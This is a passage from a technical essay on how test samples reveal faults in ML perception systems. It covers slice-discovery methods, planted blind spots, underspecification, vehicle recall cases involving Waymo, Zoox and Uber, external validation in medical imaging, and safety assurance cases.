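A team can also check its sample after a detector has passed the test. The team looks for faults in other ways, such as with new photographs, generated images or an inspection of the network's inner workings, and then asks whether the sample could have revealed the faults it finds.

If the search finds a fault that makes the detector miss its requirement, the test passed a detector that should have failed, however carefully the team chose the images. One such result doesn't show whether another sample of the same kind would have done better, because even a test that rejects 97% of detectors with a given fault passes the other 3%.

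If the search finds nothing, the result is only as good as the search, which may have the same gaps as the sample.

Burton and colleagues write the goal of such a search as the negation of their contract:

$$\exists i \in I \wedge A(i).\ \neg G(i, M(i))$$

The task is to find an input that satisfies the assumed conditions of use but whose output breaks a guarantee. This goal is too easy for a detector that is allowed to miss up to 1% of pedestrians, because any missed pedestrian meets it. A useful search has to find a kind of input on which the detector fails more often than the requirement allows.

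### The feature-map experiment

Burton and colleagues trained SqueezeNet, a small image network, on CityPersons and searched inside it for feature maps that respond to the lower part of the body. Feature maps, or channels, are grids of numbers showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs, and each layer produces many of them. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower part of a pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole map. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich and compared the results.

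One channel was active in 80.68% of cases without the mask and 25.0% with it. The other nine listed channels were active in 80% to 86% of cases without the mask and 5% to 25% with it.

The network has therefore learned features that depend on seeing the lower body. A count of hits and misses would not reveal this, because it doesn't record what a detection relied on. Burton and colleagues call for a reassessment of how well test datasets can detect faults related to the occlusion of different body parts. They give "undue focus on lower body" as an example of a systematic problem that such a dataset may not reveal.

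The measurements don't show that the focus is undue. Burton and colleagues chose these channels because they respond to lower bodies, so one would expect them to respond less when the lower bodies are masked. Other channels may respond to heads and shoulders, and the detector may be able to find a person from those alone. Burton and colleagues don't report how many masked pedestrians the detector missed, and the requirements give no number to compare that count with. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the detector violates a requirement, and it doesn't measure the detection power of any sample.

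The team could then run the detector on the masked pedestrians and count the misses. If it missed far more than the requirement allows, the team would next test it on images of real people standing behind parked cars. The default evaluation for CityPersons couldn't reveal such a fault, because it excludes people who are more than 35% occluded, as they are when their lower half is hidden.

### Grouping the errors

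In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew attention to a similar problem in medical imaging called hidden stratification, in which a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups that a model handles very differently. For example, some dermatologists mark skin lesions with ink, and Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) recount in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that some models for diagnosing skin cancer rely on these marks and perform differently without them.

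Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, looks for such groups automatically. PlaneSpot, the method that Plumb and colleagues propose, has four steps:

1. Run the network on images of one class and record its internal features and its confidence for each image.
2. Compress the features to two numbers per image, so that similar images lie close together on a plane.
3. Add the confidence as a third number and group the points into clusters.
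4. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

A cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 8 (its error rate of 0.4 times 20 errors), so it ranks above a cluster of 5 images that are all errors, which scores 5. The images should not come from the training set, because deep networks usually fit their training data so well that few errors remain to group (*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, 2025).

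Clusters come without names, and it may be unclear what their images have in common. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore start with named conditions from a description of the operating domain. They use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to tag each pedestrian, and then search for combinations of tags with high error rates. CLIP makes mistakes, especially on distant or heavily occluded people, so the method corrects the error rates. Let $e_C$ be the detector's error rate among people with a tag and $e_{\neg C}$ its error rate among people without it. If a share $p$ of the tagged people really have the attribute, and a share $q$ of the untagged people really lack it, the error rate for people with the attribute is

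$$e_S=\frac{q\,e_C-(1-p)\,e_{\neg C}}{p+q-1}$$

Suppose 70% of the people tagged "dark clothes" wear dark clothes and 95% of the untagged people don't. If the detector misses 28.6% of the tagged people and 3.9% of the untagged people, the formula gives a miss rate of 40% for people in dark clothes. This assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. Both models have difficulty with a person in deep shadow, for example.

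Newer methods let language models choose the tags. *HiBug2* (2025) reports between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors on the cars and pedestrians in KITTI. These can't all be separate faults, because slices built from combinations of tags overlap, and a search through so many slices will flag some by chance. If a detector misses 10% of people everywhere, a slice of 20 people has about a 4% chance of showing a miss rate of 25% or more. A search through 1,000 such slices would produce about 43 false leads.

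*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tags with sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes the sentences, and a model that handles both images and text rates how well each sentence fits each object. The method keeps a sentence if errors are more frequent on the objects it fits better.

To test the method, three computer-vision researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a face dataset. They defined 21 kinds of detection error, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to definitions, including work for a separate segmentation task. The new method produced 102 slices, 74% of which matched a defined kind, and it found 90% of the kinds. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, 36% of which matched a defined kind, and it found 71% of the kinds. The language model that judged the matches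 had also helped write the sentences for the new method.

At least one of the slices seems to describe a lasting weakness. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with more weight on partly hidden bicycles, its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on all bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

The 90% detection rate covers only faults that had already caused errors in the images searched, so a search that finds nothing is less reassuring than the rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' outputs with correct answers for every object outside the defined kinds, which removed the ordinary errors that a real search would face. They could not test one of their hypotheses, about cars severely occluded by trees, because there were too few examples. They acknowledge that statistical analysis may not reveal failures that are rare in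 the evaluation data.

When a team finds a fault that violates a requirement by regrouping the errors in its own test sample, the sample did contain inputs that trigger the fault. The acceptance rule passed the detector because it didn't count those errors separately, and a separate limit on errors in that subgroup might solve the problem. To find a fault that the sample never triggers, the team needs other images.

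### Generating the missing images

One source of additional test images is a text-to-image model. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues used one to generate images of minivans that varied in five conditions: viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. There were 18,720 possible combinations of all five. They chose 1,230 that together included every combination of values for any three conditions, and generated 16 images for each.

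The search found that some classifiers mistake a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, for a snowplow. One network did so in 300 of 1,000 generated images, although changing only one condition at a time didn't cause the mistake. VGG16, an older network, made the mistake in 25% of the images it was shown, and ConvNeXt-B, a newer one, in 1%.

Metzen and colleagues then selected 16 real photographs that matched the description. VGG16 got 8 of them wrong and ConvNeXt-B got 6 wrong. These errors confirm the weakness, but 6 in 16 is far more than expected if the true error rate were 1%. Either the generated images were too easy for ConvNeXt-B or the selection favoured difficult photographs. Either way, the search identified a subgroup worth checking but did not give the reliable error rate needed for comparison with a limit.

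Generated images can also produce false alarms. If the software draws a truck when asked for a minivan, a classifier that correctly answers "truck" appears to make a mistake. Metzen and colleagues say there is no reliable way to identify such cases without a source of true labels.

### Planted blind spots

Researchers can judge how far to trust a search that finds no faults by planting some and counting how many the search finds. Plumb and colleagues trained networks to detect whether a simple drawing contains a square. They mislabelled some kinds of training image, such as drawings with both a square and a circle, so that the networks would learn to get them wrong. They made 100 such cases, each with one to three of these blind spots, and ran four discovery methods on correctly labelled test images.

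A group of images returned by a method belonged to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images came from that blind spot. The method had found the blind spot if the groups belonging to it together covered at least 80% of its images. Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal, and the blind spots were subgroups such as zebras or elephants with people.

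| Method | Blind spots found in drawings | Blind spots found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even with the easier thresholds, every method did much worse on photographs. The methods also found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had several, partly because they tended to merge different blind spots into one group. Most were worse at finding narrowly defined blind spots. These occur less often, so an ordinary test sample is also likely to miss them.

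Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. In the drawings, the networks got nearly every image in a blind spot wrong. A detector that misses 15% of a subgroup, when the limit is 5%, leaves a much fainter pattern of errors. Plumb and colleagues also call it an open question whether blind spots created with wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally.

These rates can be used to update the chance that a detector is faulty after it passes a test. In the earlier example with a test power of 30%, that chance was 23%. Suppose a search that never raises a false alarm then finds no fault. The chance falls to about 13% if such searches detect 48% of faults, but only to 21% if they detect 9%.

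### What people conclude from the groups

Most discovery methods return groups of images, and a person has to decide what the images in each group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer science students who had machine-learning experience. Each student saw 12 groups of images and wrote down where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then checked these hypotheses on other images that matched the descriptions, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

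Among the 136 hypotheses with enough matching images, 73% of those based on groups from Domino were correct, compared with 49% of those based on groups from PlaneSpot. Students who saw random errors were correct 35% of the time. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Several of the researchers had helped to develop PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result.

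Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the group looked convincing. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a network recognises 90% of zebras standing near people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, so the user sees a consistent set of zebras with people, all of which the network failed to recognise. The three students who saw each group all gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the groups.

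An explanation of the failures needs to be tested on images that the search didn't select for their errors. In a case study in *VISLIX* (2025), an expert examining a car detector noticed snow in some images and used queries to create a group of snowy scenes. Such a group is a better test of whether snow explains the errors than the images in which the expert first noticed it, provided that the group includes the snowy scenes in which the detector found every car.

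### Equal scores and different faults

A successful search for failures in one trained function may provide little evidence about the next version. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many functions that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These functions may behave very differently from one another on other data.

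They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on far more images. They tested all of them on heavily altered images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies.

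| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Suppose the requirement were 45% accuracy on the images with altered contrast. If the BiT scores follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of the copies would fall short. Their scores on ordinary images would hardly help identify them, because D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between scores on ordinary and altered images, none statistically significant.

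The same thing happened with a model that detects eye disease in images of the retina. Ten copies differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy on one skin type varied more between copies than chance would usually explain (p = 0.03), but this was one of four skin types tested, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

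Underspecification limits what a test sample from the same source as the training data can reveal. Two versions of a detector can have the same miss rate on data from that source even though one fails with an unfamiliar camera. Both are equally likely to pass the test, however large the sample, so passing doesn't change the odds of the camera fault.

The ink marks on skin lesions help to predict the diagnosis in the collected images. A model can therefore score better on those images by using the marks, and retrained copies will tend to share the fault. Underspecification is different because a new random seed can remove a fault or introduce one. A team therefore has to repeat its search whenever it retrains the function, even if the data and the ordinary score stay the same.

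There is also evidence that faults are less arbitrary than this suggests. D'Amour and colleagues cite work in which larger networks trained on more data improved on both ordinary images and stress tests, so ordinary scores can help a team choose between designs even if they can't distinguish between copies of one design. In the HiBug2 experiment, the four detectors shared an average of 86% of their worst slices, defined as the 10% with the poorest box placement. The paper attributes this overlap to the inherent difficulty of the task, but some of it may come from KITTI's labels, because a badly placed reference box counts against all four detectors.

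On less familiar images, detectors can disagree sharply. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) generated images of cars with chosen colours, sizes and angles. For one kind of sports car on a grey background, one detector was wrong every time, usually reporting an aeroplane, while another was wrong 4% of the time. They chose their examples to show such differences, so these figures don't indicate how common the differences are. But the results fit the idea that detectors share weaknesses on familiar images and differ more on unfamiliar ones.

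### Whether the failures are frequent enough to matter

Some of the failures that Boreiko and colleagues found disappear after a small change. One detector mistook a purple coupe on a foggy street for a suitcase in all 16 versions of the image. When the researchers turned the car by ten degrees, the detector recognised it in all 16. They conclude that such errors occur only under very specific conditions.

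A failure like this may hardly ever occur in use. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in fog, 1 car in 20 is a coupe, 1 in 1,000 is purple, and 1 in 36 faces a direction within the relevant ten-degree range. If these conditions are independent, about 1 car in 72 million meets all four. Missing all of those cars would not noticeably change an overall miss rate of 1% or 2%.

A detector could have thousands of such narrow weaknesses, which together might make it miss the requirement. A random sample from the operating profile can reveal their combined effect without containing an example of each. If they raise the overall miss rate to 3%, the test that allows 20 misses in 1,000 will nearly always reject the detector. For an overall limit, a search is therefore most useful when the sample doesn't follow the operating profile. A search is also useful when the requirement has separate limits for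 subgroups that a random sample hardly includes.

For broader weaknesses, the earlier calculations for wheelchair users and snow have a general form. A detector that misses a share $r$ of the subgroup and $m$ of everyone else exceeds an overall limit $L$ when the subgroup's share of encounters is greater than

$$\frac{L-m}{r-m}$$

Suppose a pedestrian detector passed its test, but a search suggests that it often misses people under umbrellas. The team photographs 200 such people on new streets, without choosing them by the detector's results, and the detector misses 50 of them, or 25%. If it misses 1% of other pedestrians, umbrella users would have to make up more than 4.2% of all pedestrians for the overall miss rate to exceed a 2% limit. That is unlikely over a whole year in most cities, though it might happen where it rains a lot.

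If the requirement also sets a 5% limit for people under umbrellas, the detector clearly violates it, and the team can return to its test sample. Suppose umbrella users make up 0.6% of pedestrians, and the sample of 1,000 contained six of them. Under the rule that allows 20 misses in total, the detector would fail on less than 1% of random samples of this size. Under a separate rule that allows one miss among the six umbrella users, it would fail 47% of the time. If the sample had 40 umbrella users and the rule allowed five misses, the detector would fail about 96% of the time, while a detector exactly at the 5% limit would fail only 1.4% of the time.

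## Perception failures in use after tests had been passed

Ordinary use also reveals faults that a test sample missed, and in the United States some of them appear in public records. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recall them. For automated vehicles, the recall is usually a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents.

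These records cover whole vehicles, so many of the faults in them lie outside perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that Waymo's robotaxis drove on past stopped school buses because the software had determined that the robotaxis were in another vehicle's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo car that detected flood water it might not be able to cross and went on at reduced speed. In the four cases below, the record lists detection or classification as at least part of the cause. Three of the four come from recall reports, which are the manufacturers' own accounts, and none of those three describes the tests that the software had passed before release.

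### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. The software then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian.

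With each change, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also found that the misclassification was a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed adequately.

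Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The earlier driving had therefore included similar situations, though perhaps not a person pushing a bicycle at night. But a trip without a crash shows only that the car and its driver together avoided one. Uber expected drivers to take over when a collision was imminent, not when the software had misclassified something. If the software mistook a jaywalker for a vehicle and nobody was in danger, the driver might have had no reason to report anything.

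The NTSB describes no acceptance test with a labelled sample and a limit, so the record does not show which of the four steps of detection failed. Many ordinary tests would have been weak at the third step, recording the error. The system kept tracking the woman until the crash, so a metric that checked only whether it had found something at her position would have counted it as correct for most of those 5.6 seconds.

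Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, allow for jaywalking, and brake without the one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This shows that the new version can handle the one encounter the engineers already knew about. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, more broadly by simulating 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them. However, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so its simulation did not test perception.

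### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
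- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. The company updated the software and added hard road edges to the map, and all 672 affected vehicles had both by 6 June.

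The list helps to explain why driving tests could miss the fault. Suppose each of the four conditions holds in one pullover in ten, independently of the others. All four then occur together in one pullover in 10,000 on average, and a test with 1,000 pullovers has a 9.5% chance of including such a case. A separate test of the perception system needs only the second condition, a low score for the pole. At the same one-in-ten rate, a test with 30 independently chosen poles has about a 96% chance of including at least one low score.

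That test would reveal the fault only if it checked the damage score. If the perception system had detected the pole but given it too low a score, a count of missed poles would have recorded a success. The failure could have been in the first step, because the test contained no such pole, or in the third, because the test didn't check the score. The recall report doesn't include enough information to tell which.

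### A person lying beside the car

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying in certain places right next to the vehicle when the vehicle was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second.

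Zoox paused its driverless service, changed the software, and tested the change in simulation and with vehicles. It then put the update through what it calls its safety clearance process and installed it by 21 May. The recall covered 270 vehicles and software that had been on the road since August 2024.

A sample of street scenes recorded from moving cars would contain few such people, if any, and the evaluation might exclude those it did contain, as the CityPersons evaluation would. A test that scores each image separately could also credit the software with finding the rider in earlier frames but not record that it then lost the rider just before driving off. Zoox's account does not indicate whether any of these possible explanations is right.

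### Heavy smoke

Another empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene on 20 June 2026. Smoke hid the scene, and there were no traffic cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed under remote guidance. Zoox reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company released an update to the 105 affected vehicles on 15 July.

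Zoox describes the update as improving an existing ability to handle heavy smoke, so its engineers had evidently considered this condition before. Listing smoke as a hazard would not have ensured that the test contained smoke this thick, or enough of it to cause a failing result. It is unknown whether the earlier test contained any.

Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. This suggests that such failures are not very frequent, but their rate remains uncertain. If the events occur independently, one observed event gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number over the same amount of driving.

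### Known weaknesses and repeated repairs

A failure in use doesn't prove that a test overlooked the fault. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo cars had at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which Waymo attributes to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo adds that it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was working on updates when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024. If a test had revealed the weakness before release, the problem would have been in the fourth step, because the acceptance rule, or the people applying it, would have let the software through. If Waymo learned of the weakness from the first collisions, the test may have missed it.

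Closed freeway lanes led to two recalls in one year. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 events in which its cars entered construction zones. It attributes them to a failure to recognise the zones, wrong priorities between hazards, or both. Six events happened in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, and the other seven happened on one day in the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars probably met some of the same closures, so the 13 events may represent only about three independent encounters.

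Waymo started installing an update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November Waymo announced another recall over closed freeway lanes, while still working on the remedy. By then, California had barred its cars from freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

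If the later events had the same cause as the earlier ones, Waymo's checks on the June update missed a fault that its engineers were looking for. The later events could also have come from a different fault with a similar result. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to run the June version on recordings of both sets of events.

### New hospitals as a second sample

In medical imaging, researchers can look for failures before an accident happens by testing a finished model on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. They call this external validation. The second sample comes from different patients, equipment and working practices.

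In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The network scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

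The main reason was a shortcut based on where each X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but 1.2% of those from the NIH, and a network could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that uses no signs of pneumonia and simply ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show it than every NIH one has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by varying how common pneumonia was in the training data. When it was equally common at both sources, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When it was ten times as common at one source, the network's score rose on its own test data but not in Indiana.

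The weakness in this case was in the third step, the choice of metric. The internal sample was large and included both sources, but the combined AUC rewarded the network for recognising the hospital. Ranking by hospital would score 0.5 within either source alone, so scoring the sources separately would have removed the benefit of this shortcut. A larger sample scored in the same way would not have helped.

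The evidence that the score dropped is stronger than the evidence for how far it dropped. Only about 1% of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the external score runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Drops of this kind are common. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 81% did worse on external data. The score fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the 86 and by at least 0.10 for 24%.

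These percentages don't measure how often tests missed a fault that would make a model fail its requirement. A model can score 0.05 lower and still meet its requirement, and the new hospital may have harder cases or label them differently. An external average can also hide a weak subgroup, as in hidden stratification. But unlike recall records, which contain only failures, the review includes models whose scores held up.

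### Why recalls don't give a miss rate

The car cases show that particular faults were present in software that companies had put on the road. To know how often tests miss such faults, one would also have to count the faults that tests caught. Let $D$ be the number of requirement-violating faults that a maker's tests stopped, $M$ the number that passed and later came to light, and $U$ the number that passed and remain undiscovered. The share detected is

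$$\frac{D}{D+M+U}$$

Recall reports supply only part of $M$. Suppose a maker has four known misses and no undiscovered ones. The public record would look the same whether its tests had stopped one other fault (20% of the total) or 396 (99%).

$M$ is incomplete because a fault has to cause a noticeable event before anyone looks for it. The Zoox robotaxi's failure to keep track of a person on the ground was discovered because a scooter happened to run into the vehicle. The Waymo pole recall covers software going back to March 2022, so that weakness may have been in use for two years before the crash. Comparing companies by their number of recalls would also penalise those that search their driving records most carefully.

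### What a maker would have to publish

An outsider could estimate detection power from field data if a maker published a list of the faults found later, the software versions that had them, and the test sample as it was when each version passed. The original sample is necessary because engineers usually add images of a newly discovered failure to their tests, so today's sample may include many images of people lying beside cars even if last year's had none.

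For each fault, the maker would also have to report whether the frozen sample contained inputs that trigger it. The maker may have to search the sample by hand, since labels made before the fault was discovered are unlikely to record details such as whether a person was lying down. An outsider who also had the test outputs, labels and acceptance rule could then work through the four steps.

In an invented example, a manufacturer's tests caught 28 faults that violated the performance requirement over several years, and another 12 were found in use. The tests therefore caught 28 of the 40 known faults, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82% if the faults are independent. If another 12 are still undiscovered, the true share is 28 out of 52, or 54%. The 28 must be confirmed violations, because counting versions that the tests wrongly rejected would make the tests look better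 than they are.

Suppose that, of 12 missed faults, 7 had no triggering inputs in the frozen samples, 2 had triggering inputs but the labels were missing, and 3 caused errors that the test recorded but the acceptance rule allowed. The maker would need different images for the 7, better labels for the 2 and separate limits for the 3.

Evaluators can estimate a test's power to reveal such a fault by collecting new images of the triggering condition, measuring how often the function fails on them, and estimating how common the condition is in use. Together with the sample size and the acceptance rule, these two figures give the power for that fault, by the same calculation as for the wheelchair fault. Running the released versions on their frozen samples again would add nothing to the estimate, because they all passed.

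Averaging such figures over only the missed faults would underestimate the test's power, because faults that are easy to detect rarely reach the road. Suppose a test has a power of 90% for half of all faults and 10% for the other half. Out of 100 faults, it misses 50, and 45 of those are hard to detect. Its average power over the missed faults is 18%, although it detects 50% of all faults. Records of faults caught before release are therefore as important as records of failures on the road.

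Publishing a test sample of street images would expose identifiable people, and developers could train on the sample, which would spoil it for later tests. A maker could instead deposit each frozen sample with an independent laboratory on the day the software passes. When someone finds a fault, the laboratory could search the sample for inputs that trigger it and publish the count without releasing the images.

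## Assurance cases that rest on a test sample

Before a pedestrian detector goes on the road, its maker has to convince others that it is safe enough. In an assurance case, the maker breaks a broad claim, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Safety engineers often draw this in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for claims, circles for evidence, and lines from each claim to whatever supports it.

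Each line between a claim and its evidence is itself an assumption. If the claim is "the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians" and the evidence is "11 misses in 1,000", drawing a line between them doesn't show why this particular sample should be enough to establish the claim.

### Assurance claim points

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed marking such places in the diagram and attaching a second argument to each, about how much confidence the step deserves. They called the marked places assurance claim points. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the three types from that proposal:

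- Asserted context: the background information is valid, for instance that the car will drive only in German cities.
- Asserted solution: a piece of evidence is trustworthy and suits its purpose, for instance that the test labels are correct.
- Asserted inference: the narrower claims really do add up to the broader one.

For each step in an assurance case, the author has to give reasons to believe it, list the remaining doubts, and show that they are too small to matter. One doubt about the test score is whether the sample included any wheelchair users.

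Burton and colleagues' 2019 argument has six claim points. The first two concern the system around the detector, namely whether the assumptions about its conditions of use are valid and whether its performance requirements are strict enough to keep the vehicle safe. The third covers the choice of model and training process, and the fourth covers the training data. The fifth is about whether the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim, which includes whether the sample can reveal faults. The sixth is about whether the test results are sufficient to support that claim. An assurance case built on this pattern therefore needs an argument that the sample can reveal faults, even if the test score is excellent.

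### The 2019 verdict on two kinds of evidence

Burton and colleagues then judged two kinds of evidence, an ordinary test dataset and a robustness analysis, against their four supporting claims. The robustness analysis searches for small changes to an image that would alter the network's answer.

| Claim | Test dataset | Robustness analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Gives an overall score but may not reveal specific systematic weaknesses; poorly suited to robustness problems | Looks only for faults that small changes to an image expose |
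| Relevance | Errors show real weaknesses on realistic inputs, but the vehicle may differ from the recording platform | Unclear how the results relate to performance in use |
| Representativeness | Probably shares biases with the training data and may lack rare critical cases | Exhaustive around each image, but depends on which images the team picks |
| Extrapolation | Limited by the dataset's size and distribution; not aimed at particular causes | No clear method for extending the results to all inputs |

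They conclude that existing approaches provide evidence of only limited value for a safety case. They base this conclusion mostly on reasoning rather than on measurements of the power to detect faults.

Robustness analysis has the advantage of starting from an explicit description of the faults it covers, including the size of the changes to the image. If the analysis is sound, it finds every fault of that kind around the images it examines. A test dataset usually comes without such a description, so nobody can say which faults it should have revealed. But small changes to pixel values don't turn a standing person into a wheelchair user, so a complete robustness analysis of 1,000 images without wheelchairs would not reveal the wheelchair fault either.

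### What current guidance asks of test data

Burton and Herd require datasets that can reveal faults. In their argument, the datasets must cover the input space representatively, come from suitable sources, and include enough "data capable of revealing triggering conditions", which are conditions of use that expose a weakness in the function. The training and verification data must also be independent.

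The evidence they suggest for this is weaker than the claim. It consists of a specification of the data's desired properties, a selection policy, links from those properties to the safety requirements, a check of the data's balance, and an analysis of how well the data cover the input space and the known triggering conditions. A coverage analysis can show that the sample includes foggy conditions, but not that a detector that performs poorly in fog would fail the test. None of the suggested evidence involves running a faulty function on the data.

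Burton and Herd also explain why a precise score can leave so much doubt. Following the economist Sheila Dow, they distinguish four levels of uncertainty: randomness in the world, statistical confidence in an estimate, the completeness of the evidence, and knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work. A narrow confidence interval around a miss rate addresses only the first two. The doubt is at the third level if the team knows its sample lacks wheelchair users, and at the fourth if nobody has thought of wheelchairs. Burton and Herd consider reliable numbers impossible at the fourth level.

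The most detailed public guidance on building this kind of assurance case comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the process again with a road-sign detector as the example.

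The 2021 guidance marks its binding parts with the word "shall". The data requirements shall consider four properties:

- Relevance: the data match the intended use, for instance in the position of the camera.
- Completeness: the data cover the ways in which conditions can vary.
- Accuracy: the labels and measurements are correct.
- Balance: the samples have a suitable distribution over classes and features.

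Completeness can be demanding. For example, a classifier for 43 road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, has 16,856 combinations of sign and conditions. The team looks for missing combinations and explains why it can do without them. Verification must also be sufficiently independent of development.

According to the guidance, verification data should be more than a representative sample. The team should collect them "with the aim of testing the models to breaking point", looking for realistic ways the function might fail. One suggested case combines fog, rain, ice and a car approaching on the wrong side of the road. But this passage contains no "shall", and the guidance gives no way to measure whether the team succeeded.

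In the AMLAS argument, evidence of detection power would support the claim that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the safety requirement. The team supports this claim with a log in which it justifies its tests. It could record there how many faulty detectors its test rejected, or it could list only weather conditions. A team following AMLAS therefore has to try to find failures, but it does not have to prove that its sample would reveal them.

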